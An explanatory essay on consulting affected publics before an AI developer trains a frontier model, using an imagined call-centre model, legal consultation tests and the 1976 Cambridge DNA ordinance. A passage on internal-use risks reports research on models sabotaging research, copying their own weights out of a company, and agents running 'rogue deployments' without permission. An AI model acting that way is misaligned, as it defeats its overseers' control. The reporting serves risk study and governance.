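# Consulting affected publics before an AI system is built

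## What it means to consult the public before an AI system is built

Consulting the public before an AI system is built means asking the people whose lives it may change what they think of it, while its developer can still change or drop the plan. The developer is the company or public body that decides to train an AI model and controls the training. Public bodies have long consulted people on transport, health care and the environment, and the Danish parliament has heard lay panels on new technologies since the late 1980s. Large AI developers rarely consult the public, and when they do, they have usually built the model already.

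The timing matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because one model can change work in countries where its developer has no office. For example, a developer planning its next frontier model might expect it to handle, among other tasks, most of the calls and messages that call centre staff now answer.

### From plan to release

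The developer first decides whether to train the model, and for what purpose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, treats this as the first decision a group could make together. Engineering accounts usually start later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, lists data as the first stage and omits the decision to build.

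Next, staff and hired data workers collect and filter examples from across the internet. Their choices determine which languages and whose writing the model can learn from, and which dangerous material is left out. The developer then needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the machinery to run them, and the amount it secures determines how big the training run can be. The safety report counts compute as part of pretraining, but a developer has to secure it beforehand. Compute is expensive, and all the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

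Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns most of what it knows from the data. Post-training determines how the model behaves and which skills it develops. The developer can reward good answers and penalise bad ones, or train the model to follow a constitution, a written set of principles. In the call centre case, the developer would decide during post-training whether the model tells callers that it is a machine and when it passes them to a human.

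Before outsiders see the model, the developer's own staff may use it, and the developer decides which tasks to use it for and which internal systems it can access. Outsiders learn little about this step. At release, the developer decides who else may use the model and on what terms. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), nobody can recall them.

In practice, the stages overlap, and developers keep updating models after release. The safety report also found that, since January 2025, capability gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. This limits what an early consultation can do. Strictly, "before the system is built" means before pretraining begins, and people who approved the call centre plan then might later encounter a model with skills that nobody had described to them.

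### Five things that go by one name

When a developer announces that it has "involved the public", it may have done any of five quite different things.

Before building an AI system, a developer can inform, survey or consult the public. It informs people when it publishes a post about the coming model and expects no reply. It surveys them when, for example, it pays a polling firm to ask 2,000 adults whether they would mind a machine answering their calls. The survey collects the current opinions of people, most of whom haven't seen the plan. To consult people, the developer publishes the plan in enough detail for them to judge it, invites comments from call centre workers and others, and later tells them what it did with the comments. Even then, the developer chooses the question and makes the decision.

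Deliberation takes longer. The developer, or preferably an independent organiser, brings a group together for several days. The members hear from supporters and critics of the plan, question them, argue with one another and write recommendations. Much of the purpose is to give members a chance to change their minds. Even a long and excellent deliberation can leave the decision with the developer. Asking for consent gives that decision to a body that can speak for the call centre workers, and a refusal stops the project.

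An opinion poll can give a different answer from the one the same people reach after studying and discussing a technology. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Richard Sclove, Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) describes a 2008 forum in which 74 lay people from six American states discussed technologies for enhancing human abilities, over two weekends in person and nine online sessions. The share who expected the benefits to society to exceed the risks fell from 82% at the start to 66% at the end. That drop is about a dozen people, so it is weak evidence about Americans in general.

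Specialists use the same words for different kinds of public engagement. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) lists more than 100 methods and sorts them by the direction in which information flows. In "communication" it flows from the sponsor to the public, in "consultation" it flows from the public to the sponsor without formal dialogue, as in an opinion poll, and only "participation" involves an exchange that can change minds. The *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, require more of consultation, because the authority must also supply relevant information and report back on the outcome. It is therefore worth asking whether a promise to "consult" about the call centre model means only a web questionnaire or also a commitment to inform people and report back.

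The highest level on the OECD's scale, above consultation, is "engagement", in which citizens help to set the agenda and propose options. The guidelines note that the authority still makes the final decision in many cases, so even engagement falls short of consent. Researchers on participation in AI often use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" instead, which ranks methods by how much power people get. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots would rank low on any such scale. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a paper on improving such tools, warns developers against stopping at ratings and surveys. The buttons also can't be used for early consultation, because they need a working model.

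### Who the public is

The affected public is everyone whose life a system may change, whether or not they use it. For the imagined model, this includes the call centre workers and the people who ring a helpline and reach a machine. The customers are the companies that pay for the service, and the users are the people who work with it directly, such as a supervisor who sets it up each morning.

Developers already talk to customers and users, but this may not amount to consulting the public. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, gives two reasons. User research tends to focus on existing or likely users and on improving or marketing the product, and it often happens when the design is largely finished. A study of satisfied customers would miss the person in one of the guidance's examples, who talks to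 a customer support chatbot without realising that an AI is deciding whether to pass on the complaint or refuse service.

Organised interest groups, such as trade unions, associations of call centre firms and disability charities, have staff, money and a settled position, so they can read a technical plan and respond within weeks. Most individual citizens cannot, and the OECD advises organisers to give them time, information and resources before expecting a useful answer. Consulting a union does not replace consulting workers, many of whom may not belong to one, but the union knows things about shift patterns and contracts that a random citizen does not.

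An entire affected public is too large to hold a discussion, so organisers usually convene a mini-public, a small group chosen by lottery (sortition) to resemble the population. Its members learn about a question and discuss it before answering. An organiser might write to 10,000 addresses picked at random, then draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas so that its ages, sexes, regions and levels of education roughly match the country's. An open meeting is likely to be less representative, because it attracts the people who feel strongly enough to come.

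A panel chosen by lottery can closely resemble the country and still leave out the people with most to lose. In the call centre case, if one adult in a hundred works in a call centre, a panel of 15 drawn from the whole population has about an 86% chance of including no call centre workers.

### From expert offices to lay panels

Technology assessment is the practice of studying a technology's likely effects in order to advise those who must decide about it. The United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office's experts wrote long reports for members of Congress until Congress closed it in 1995. Sclove, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, credited the reports with a lot of useful information but objected to the values hidden in them. The office routinely considered economic growth and efficiency, but did not routinely consider satisfaction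 at work or the power of corporations over their workers. It also never found a way to bring in the informed views of ordinary people.

European parliaments set up similar offices, and some of these also involved the public. Participedia (2010), an online library of public participation, dates the Danish Board of Technology to 1986. From the start, the board was meant to advise parliament impartially and encourage public debate. It devised the consensus conference, in which about 15 lay people question experts in public and write a joint report. Britain tried the method on plant biotechnology in 1994, with a panel that included a road sweeper and an airline pilot (Open University, *Consensus conferences*). This kind of work, in which lay people join experts in judging a technology, is called participatory technology assessment.

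Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue that hiring better experts is not enough. If politicians choose the goals and scientists merely supply the means, power settles the goals and nobody tests them against what is known. If experts decide everything, they pass off choices about values as technical findings. Goals and facts have to be checked against each other, and that takes an informed public debate. On this view, participation is an essential part of technology assessment. Economists and engineers can estimate how many call centre jobs a model could replace, but whether the gain is worth it is a question not for them alone.

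Hennen conceded that the panels usually had minimal direct influence on political decisions, though he thought the same was true of independent scientific advice.

### The word "upstream"

In the early 2000s, British writers began to argue that public consultations came too late. They compared innovation to a river, with research near the source and products on the market further down. The best-known version of the argument is *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos. Wilsdon and Willis wrote that British scientists had first responded to public distrust with education and then, after the scandals over mad cow disease and genetically modified (GM) food, with dialogue. Britain held a large debate on GM crops in 2003, *GM Nation?*, but critics said it came too late to influence the direction of research or the commitments that companies and institutions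 had already made.

Wilsdon and Willis wanted engagement to start earlier and to ask different questions. Officials kept asking whether a technology was safe, but people also wanted to know who would own it, who would benefit and what it was for. Those questions are pointless once the investment has been made. The British government adopted the term in the same year, in its ten-year strategy for science, but it hoped early debate would keep public scepticism from holding technologies back. The two aims conflict when the public dislikes the plan. A developer that consults early to learn whether it should build the call centre model must be ready to accept a refusal, while one that wants a smoother launch will treat the same answer as a communication problem.

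Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, became the test case. For *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) interviewed 24 people with a stake in the nanotechnology debate. Their working definition of upstream engagement was dialogue and deliberation among affected parties early in research and development, "in advance of significant applications or social controversy". They described nanotechnology as still upstream in three senses: many funding decisions were still to come, its more radical effects were hypothetical, and the public had hardly heard of it.

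The imagined model passes only part of this test. Its developer has not yet committed the money, and its effects are uncertain. But by early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, and many of them have opinions about it. Those opinions may matter because, in a comparison of 16 participatory procedures that Hennen reported, politicians and others took up the results more readily when they had not yet formed a position, and less readily when interest groups had entrenched positions and a decision was close.

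Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon also doubted the river metaphor, because it suggests a single course from laboratory to market, whereas technology and society shape each other throughout. The metaphor fits frontier models especially badly, since a developer may be planning one model while releasing another.

### What people have had a say in so far

Some AI projects do involve people early. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, collected 131 projects that gave outsiders some documented influence over an AI system, and 85 of them involved people in formulating the problem. Only 16 did so in model training and 9 in model development. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census, and it leans towards public, civic and humanitarian projects. By contrast, *Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that most efforts involve people in only one phase and leave experts to define the problem. The difference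 may be partly due to selection, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way to influence decisions. Even projects that involve users closely tend to exclude them from technical decisions. In the cases that *Participatory AI* (2025) describes, researchers typically chose the model's architecture, training procedure and objectives.

Public consultation can start before a working system exists. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) describes a project in Los Angeles County in which researchers asked residents about an AI tool for judging wildfire risk when it existed only as sketches of screens, written scenarios and simulated results. The researchers could sketch the tool because it had one purpose and would serve one county, whereas a developer planning a general-purpose model has no comparable picture to show people.

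Most of the public input that large developers have sought concerns how a model should behave once pretraining is over. The developers themselves decided to build the model. In Collective Constitutional AI, the best-known of their experiments, the AI company Anthropic gathered the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles a chatbot should follow, and used them in post-training.

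## Deciding whether to ask before training starts

Developers that want the public's view of their next model can ask for it before pretraining, but most wait until they have a model to show. Interview studies cited in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) suggest that commercial AI labs tend to involve the public in narrow, quick consultations, and seldom in deciding what a product is for. Asking earlier takes time and money, and the developer may get an answer it doesn't want.

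### Control and knowledge

The standard argument for asking early comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies have invested in the technology and other systems depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. In the call centre case, the developer might lose a few months of staff time if it dropped the plan before training. Three years after release, the companies that bought the service may have closed their call centres, and the people who knew how to run them will have found other work.

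The dilemma supports asking while the system is still easy to change, but it also implies that neither the developer nor the public will know much then. A consultation can show the developer which effects people would regard as harm and which benefits they would accept in return, but it can't supply the missing facts about what the model's effects will be.

Collingridge's own remedy was to keep decisions easy to correct by preferring reversible options and watching for mistakes. A developer could do this without consulting anyone early. For example, it could release the call centre model to three companies first and require them to keep enough human staff to switch back. This can replace early consultation only to the extent that the developer can still undo the harm once the model exists.

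### Risks inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the only users of a new model for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic internally used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

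*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes three ways a model could harm outsiders before release. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. The essay also treats training as much harder to reverse than release. A developer can end the risk of misuse by customers by withdrawing a model, but a developer that stops training still holds weights that someone could steal. Deleting them would not help if a thief already had a copy. A refusal before training would prevent the risk of theft, but by release the weights would already have been exposed to it.

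Some models may never be released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research argue that companies will have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. A system that can do the work of AI researchers helps its owner build the next one, so the leading company could pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues worry that such a company could gain great economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. A developer that consulted people only at release would never consult anyone about a system it kept to itself.

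Much of this is still a forecast, but there is some direct evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside four large companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

A sceptic can accept all this and still think a lay panel is the wrong remedy. Security staff prevent theft, and monitoring catches misbehaving agents. METR itself recommends earlier testing, better forecasts of model capabilities, stronger security and more disclosure. Governments have begun to mandate some of these measures. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, although *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most legal duties still begin when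 a developer releases a system to outsiders.

The sceptic is right about the technical work, but security staff can at best reduce the risk of theft and estimate what remains. As Hennen argued about technology assessment in general, experts should not decide alone whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

### What developers owe the public

There is also a moral case for giving the people at risk a say. METR objects that labs which build models in secret put the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". The Institute for Human Rights and Business goes further in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), which calls for companies to treat people whose lives AI materially affects as holders of rights and to give them a real say in how AI is developed. In the call centre case, the developer's shareholders would take most of the profit while the workers risked their wages. The moral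 argument is that nobody may impose such an arrangement on others without hearing them first.

The claim that developers owe a say to the people they put at risk needs defending. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, though they owe them care, and compensation after an accident. Perhaps developers likewise owe the public safe practices, honest information and payment for damage, but not a say. METR's essay mainly calls for information and independent scrutiny, so that people can "give input or prepare".

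The comparison with driving weakens as a risk becomes larger and harder to escape or compensate for. A developer could pay into a fund for call centre workers who lose their jobs, but it could not compensate the victims of a biological weapon made with a stolen model. Pedestrians also benefit from roads and can vote on speed limits, while a call centre worker in Manila has no vote in the country where the developer trains its model. These differences make a reasonable case for giving the public a say before a developer takes the largest risks (whether the public may also refuse is a question about consent), but a much weaker case for a say in every training run.

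A consultation may also fail to fulfil the obligation to the people affected. IHRB reports that communities near planned data centres often say that companies consult them but do not listen.

### An experiment on timing

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether it matters to people when they are heard. They gave undergraduates a clerical task in a laboratory, with a target for how much work to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some could not give it at all.

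The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who had no voice did. People therefore seem to value both the chance to influence a decision and being heard.

This favours asking early if a developer wants people to regard its decision as fair. But consultation that could not change the decision also raised fairness ratings somewhat, so a developer could improve its ratings by inviting comments on a model it had already decided to build. A survey in which participants say they felt fairly treated is therefore poor evidence that anyone listened to them.

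Later research has often confirmed that people judge a procedure to be fairer when they can speak before the decision, but how badly they react to being asked late may depend on who is asking. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments that compared voice before and after a leader's decision. Late voice produced more negative emotions and more willingness to withdraw only when the leader was highly confident. These experiments measured different reactions from those in the 1990 study, so they extend it rather than strictly replicate it. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, asking late is riskier for a developer whose chief executive talks with great certainty about the future.

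The experiment differs from a public consultation in important ways. Each student had little to lose and was speaking about their own next task to the person who would set it. A developer could hear from perhaps a hundred of the millions of people its model may affect, and the experiment did not test how the rest would feel about strangers speaking for them. It also measured how fair the procedure seemed, but a procedure that seems fair can still lead to a bad decision.

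### Judging a model that nobody has seen

Critics of early consultation doubt that people can say anything useful about a system that does not exist. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. The researchers imagine asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher would have to guess when this would matter, but could discuss an AI tutor for their own classroom in detail, because they know the pupils and the trade-offs. Suresh and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought about AI differently when given a realistic task instead of an abstract one. They also warn that inviting marginalised people to imagine distant technologies can frustrate them when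 they have urgent problems.

The teacher's difficulty comes partly from the question. Before training, the developer can ask about a model's purpose and who should gain from it. Wilsdon and Willis found that people wanted to raise these kinds of questions about new technologies. People who have waited on hold for 40 minutes, or lost a job to an automated system, can discuss whether a company should build a model to replace phone staff, and on what terms. They don't need a demonstration for that, although the developer could let them try its current model and explain what it expects the next one to do better.

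An early answer is still of limited value, because the finished model may have skills that the panel never considered. If the model could persuade customers to drop their complaints, for example, the developer would have to ask the panel again. A developer that can run only one consultation, and mainly wants to know how its model should behave, would do better to wait until people can use the model.

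### Finding the affected group

An organiser who consults on a new road can identify the people who live near it. Cohen and Suzor point out that the group affected by a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses and effects. Suresh and colleagues go further, concluding that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape a model meant to work for everyone.

They reached this conclusion by reviewing how developers and researchers had involved outsiders in such models. The methods included paying people to compare answers, gathering principles for a constitution and recruiting experts to look for weaknesses. In most of these efforts, outsiders supplied opinions or expertise, and the developer decided what to do with them. People who voted on a constitution had little say over whether to develop the model or what data to train it on.

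Suresh and colleagues offer two explanations. First, companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders, rarely bear legal liability for what others do with their models, and expose themselves to criticism when they work with community groups. Second, useful participation draws on knowledge of a particular place or trade, which a general-purpose model leaves out.

They therefore propose to move most participation away from the model itself. They would add a layer between the model and its uses for each field, such as health care or journalism, which non-profits, unions or local governments could run. In their medical example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents to improve a tool that transcribes appointments, and set rules for its use. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the tool. For call centres, a union and a consumer group might agree on when a machine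 must pass a caller to a human, and each helpline could choose whether to use the model.

This is a good way to govern how a model is used, but it begins after the most expensive decision has been made. A helpline that refuses the call centre model protects its own staff and callers, but its refusal doesn't prevent theft from the developer's computers and does little for workers at competing helplines that accept the model.

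The evidence for the ceiling is also incomplete, because most of the efforts in the review adjusted or tested a model that already existed. Their modest results do not show what would happen if a developer asked before training. Developers can also sometimes tell in advance who will be affected. If someone could use a stolen model to build a weapon, the risk falls on everyone, and a panel drawn by lottery from the whole population is a reasonable place to start. A developer that expects to earn its money from call centres can identify the workers and callers, even if it cannot foresee every other use. The explanation based on companies' incentives is harder to rebut, because a developer has even more reason to keep control when the decision involves hundreds of millions of dollars.

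### Leaving it to elected governments

Perhaps companies should not be organising public participation at all. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. The paper makes five objections. Wider participation does not meet a real need for legitimacy, and it duplicates existing institutions. It takes time and money in ways that create new injustices. It can overlook moral problems and create others. Finally, it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that carry out collective decisions.

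This is a serious argument when applied to the call centre model. Parliament can tax the developer, pay for retraining and ban deceptive machines, and voters can remove a government that does these things badly. A panel funded by the developer can do none of this. Workers who spend three weekends on the panel also give up time that the developer's managers would be paid for.

The objection is strongest when a government knows about the plan and has authority over its effects. Neither condition holds reliably for frontier models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that governments can generally see little of what happens inside AI companies, and no government answers to everyone a global model affects. Consultation also need not compete with parliament. The Danish Board of Technology ran its lay panels partly to advise parliament, and a developer could send its panel's report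 to legislators before committing the money.

Political philosophers remain divided over democratising AI. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) examine eight sceptical arguments and conclude that each rests on a misconception. But Cohen and Suzor lend support to Himmelreich's doubts, though they are much more sympathetic to public involvement. They note that a company running its own consultation can leave contentious matters off the agenda and decide which recommendations are feasible. They propose helping people contest companies' decisions from outside, through independent organisations with their own sources of information. At the least, a private developer should not present its panel's approval as a democratic mandate.

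### Losing the lead

Developers also argue that while a careful developer consults, a less careful rival trains its model, takes the customers and sets the terms for everyone. If AI speeds up AI research, as Stix and colleagues expect, a short delay could leave the careful developer permanently behind, and the public would have been consulted about a model that no longer mattered much.

The risk of being overtaken by a rival justifies skipping a consultation only if the delay would be long enough for the rival to take the lead, and only if the developer is safer than that rival. Every developer has an incentive to believe it is the safer one. If all of them reason this way, none of them consults the public, and the public faces the same race with no say in it.

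The delay may also be shorter than it looks. A developer needs months to collect data and secure chips, and a panel can meet during that time. If the consultation takes three months and two of them overlap with this work, it delays training by one month. But to leave the decision open, the developer must be able to cancel its orders, and suppliers may charge for that. Separately, publishing the plan could help rivals.

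If a month's delay would decide the race, one company cannot solve the problem alone. A law requiring every frontier developer to consult would remove the disadvantage within one country, and an agreement between governments could extend the requirement to others. Some proposals go further and would have a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. Until such rules exist, competition is a reason to start consultation early and keep it short. It justifies abandoning consultation only if a developer can show that the race is close and that a rival is clearly more dangerous.

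### Wanting a say and taking part

American voters appear to want public control of AI, at least in general terms. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for the news site Semafor. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. Half of the sample said AI was moving too fast.

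The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed in a failed run for Congress. That doesn't make the result false, but the result depends on which alternatives people were offered, and few would choose billionaires. If the question used the same contrast as the report, it would have drawn more support for public control than one that offered elected officials or independent experts as alternatives. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at best, and a change of wording can easily move an answer by more than that. A voter could also want the public to decide without supporting consultation before training, and simply want Congress to pass a law.

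The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. Many people who tell a pollster that the public should decide would probably not give up several weekends to help, just as someone can support trial by jury without wanting to serve on a jury.

Low willingness to take part affects who participates. If 4% of people accept an invitation sent to 10,000, the organiser has 400 volunteers, more than enough for a panel of 100. But the 9,600 who declined or ignored the invitation may care less about AI or have less free time, and quotas for age and education won't correct for that. Timing can also affect who takes part. In energy planning, early meetings about broad aims tend to attract people who care about the environment, while later meetings about a specific local project attract its opponents. A developer that asks early may therefore hear too little from people who would object once the plan affected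 their own workplace, and may need to recruit and pay them specifically.

### When asking early is worth the cost

A developer can roughly calculate whether asking early is worth the money. Let *C* be the full cost of the consultation, including delay, *p* the chance that it leads to a better decision, and *L* the loss that decision would avoid. On these terms alone, asking early pays if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the consultation costs $3 million, and the developer would lose $200 million on a call centre model if public opposition later forced it to withdraw the product. The consultation then pays for itself if it has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing that loss.

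These figures include only the developer's money. Harm to workers, callers and bystanders belongs in *L* too, and it can be far larger than the developer's loss. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely, but it is higher when the question concerns a purpose or a risk that people can understand without seeing the model, and when the organiser can find the people with the most to lose. It is lower when the developer only wants to settle details of the model's behaviour, which people can judge better later.

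Developers have the strongest reason to consult affected people before training when a model differs sharply from earlier ones, carries risks that begin with training, or has a main use that threatens an identifiable group. They have little reason to do so for a routine update to a model that people already use, where they can easily change course after release.

The value of asking also depends on whether the developer would act on an unwelcome answer. If the chips are on order and the directors will not reconsider, consultation has almost no chance of changing the decision to train, however well the panel deliberates. The developer should then announce that decision as final and consult people on something it can still change, such as which calls the model may handle without a human.

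## Choosing the decision to put to the public, and the moment

Building a model takes many decisions over a year or more, and each one limits the ones that follow. A panel can meet well before training and still find that the developer has already settled the purpose, ordered the chips and collected the data. Public authorities have long had the same problem with school closures and power stations, and the law has two tests of whether a consultation comes early enough.

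### Two legal tests of "before"

The English test comes from a dispute over schools. The London borough of Brent planned to close four of them and merge them with others. Most parents received a brief document on 4 or 5 June, with very little in it about costs, and had to reply by 15 June. When the case came to court in 1985, the challengers' barrister, Stephen Sedley, argued that a proper consultation has to meet four requirements:

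- The proposals are still at a formative stage, meaning that they can still change.
- The proposer gives enough reasons for people to consider the plan intelligently and respond.
- People have adequate time to do so.
- The proposer conscientiously takes their answers into account before making the final decision.

Judges later adopted Sedley's list, which lawyers call the Gunning principles after the case. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) recounts this history and explains when the principles apply. English common law imposes no general duty to consult, but a public body must consult if a statute requires it, if the body has promised to consult or has regularly done so, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. The court held that the Gunning principles did not apply to a survey of disabled people that the government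 had run before publishing a disability strategy.

A private company planning a training run has no duty to follow the Gunning principles, but it can adopt them as its own standard. A ministry that wanted to train a model for its own helplines might have to follow them.

The other test is in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 UN environmental treaty that binds most European countries but not the United States. Under Article 6(4), governments must provide for early public participation, "when all options are open". The article covers permits for projects such as power stations. A training run needs no such permit, although a large data centre may.

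The Aarhus test is stricter than the Gunning test. A council can pass Gunning with a plan it already prefers, as long as it is willing to change it. Aarhus requires all options to be open, including dropping the project. If the developer of the call centre model consults people in spring, when it has only an outline plan and can still cancel its chip order, it passes both tests. If it waits until autumn, when it has paid for the chips but would still reconsider what the model is for, it can pass the Gunning test on the model's purpose but fails the Aarhus test on the project as a whole.

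Governments also consult too late. The European Environmental Bureau (2026), a federation of environmental groups, collected the rulings of the committee that monitors compliance with the convention, with a separate heading for participation after construction had started or finished. Plans can have the same problem. The Ecologic Institute criticised a 2016 European Commission proposal on national energy and climate plans because it did not guarantee people a say while all options were still open.

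In one of the English cases, Brent adopted a scheme that differed from the one it had shown to parents, and the judge held that it should have consulted them again. Similarly, if a panel approves a model that drafts replies for human staff, and the developer then decides to train one that replaces the staff, the developer needs to go back to the panel.

The public should also hear about the alternatives. The London borough of Haringey consulted residents on a cut in council tax relief and mentioned only the option it preferred. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reports that the Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one, because that would have been disproportionate. Residents should have been told, at least briefly, about other ways to cover the shortfall and why the council had rejected them. The call centre panel should likewise be told about the options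 of building a model that assists staff and of building nothing. A bad consultation may be hard to correct later, since even people who win in court may find that the decision stands.

### What a developer can still change, and until when

The decisions in a training run are never all open at once. The table shows the best time to put each decision to the public and what it takes to change it afterwards.

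| Decision | Who can change it | When to ask | Cost of changing it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Directors and major investors | Before the chip order becomes binding | Cancellation fees at first, then the whole cost of training |
| Capability targets and limits | Research leaders and directors | Before the team fixes the model's size and data | Further training can suppress a skill but may not remove it |
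| Data sources | The data team, sometimes courts | Before pretraining | Removing a source with certainty means training again |
| Compute and its siting | The developer or its cloud supplier, planning authorities | Before planning permission, often years before the run | The building and its power supply are already there |
| Behavioural principles | The post-training team | Once people can try a model, then at intervals | Usually some further training and testing |
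| Conditions for internal use | Directors and security staff | Before staff have a usable version | New rules are cheap, but nobody can reverse a theft |
| Release | Directors, sometimes governments | After testing, before customers sign contracts | The developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

The decision to build becomes more expensive to reverse when the developer signs contracts, and increasingly so during training. After pretraining, the developer can still decline to release the model, but it has already spent the money to train it.

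Capabilities are harder to put to a panel, because developers can predict a model's overall performance from its size, data and computing power much better than its particular skills. They do have some control over those skills. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons can leave detailed virology papers out of the training data. If it includes them and later trains the model to refuse dangerous questions, the model may still have the knowledge, and a determined user may find a way to extract it. In the call centre case, a model that has learned to talk callers out of their complaints may do so again under an instruction the developer never tested.

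Call centres hold millions of recordings of their staff at work, which would be excellent material for training this model to replace them. The workers may well object. If the developer has mixed the recordings into the pretraining data, it can be certain of removing their influence only by training the model again without them. If it instead keeps them for post-training, it can respond to an objection by returning to the pretrained model and repeating, at most, the post-training. A panel could ask for this arrangement, which follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct.

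Siting follows a different timetable. A data centre takes years to plan and build and then serves many models, so it often exists before a developer plans a particular training run. A panel on the call centre model would meet too late to influence where the data centre is built. People who live nearby need a say when the company applies for planning permission, which is also when the Aarhus test may apply.

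Behavioural principles are much easier to revise. A developer can change its constitution after pretraining and repeat part of post-training, and it can do this again after release if customers use the model on the developer's computers. It could take only weeks to reverse a rule about when the model passes a caller to a human. This is another reason to leave such rules until people can try the model. It is also why a consultation on behaviour cannot replace one on the decision to build.

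The last two decisions, on internal use and release, are due at different times. The developer should have rules for internal use before pretraining produces anything staff can run. A panel that meets before training can cover those rules too. The decision on release can wait for test results, but it can't wait until call centres have given their staff notice.

Before training, a panel should consider whether to build the model, what its purpose should be, which data to use, and which capabilities to avoid. If the panel has time for only one question, it should discuss the purpose, because the answer affects all the others.

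### Cambridge, 1976

While Harvard University was still planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, put a decision about the research to a group of residents. In this research, scientists join genetic material from different organisms, and biologists disagreed about the danger. The laboratory would operate at P3, the second strictest of four levels of physical containment.

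In February 1976, Harvard advertised a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. The stated subject was "renovating" space for research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the controversy, notes that the advertisement did not mention recombinant DNA and that few people came. The notice came early enough, but it gave readers too little information to respond intelligently.

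In June a newspaper cover story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard. The city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two strictest containment levels, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

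The city manager, James Sullivan, then appointed a review board of nine residents. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) said he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and most of them already had a settled view. The members he chose included a structural engineer, a nun who worked as a hospital board's secretary, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor.

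The board heard 75 hours of testimony over about four months (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*). In December it recommended that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones. At the council meeting that followed, Mayor Vellucci's amendment for a total ban failed, and he then voted with everyone else for the board's proposals (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

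The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed nine to none on 7 February. It banned experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory and specially weakened bacteria could provide. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to monitor whether any survived in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one member from outside the institution. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the laboratory.

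Cambridge could consult its residents in time because it could make the universities wait. Without the moratorium, Harvard could have continued with its plans while the board heard witnesses. A developer that promises to consult before training needs a similar constraint, such as a public commitment not to start before a certain date.

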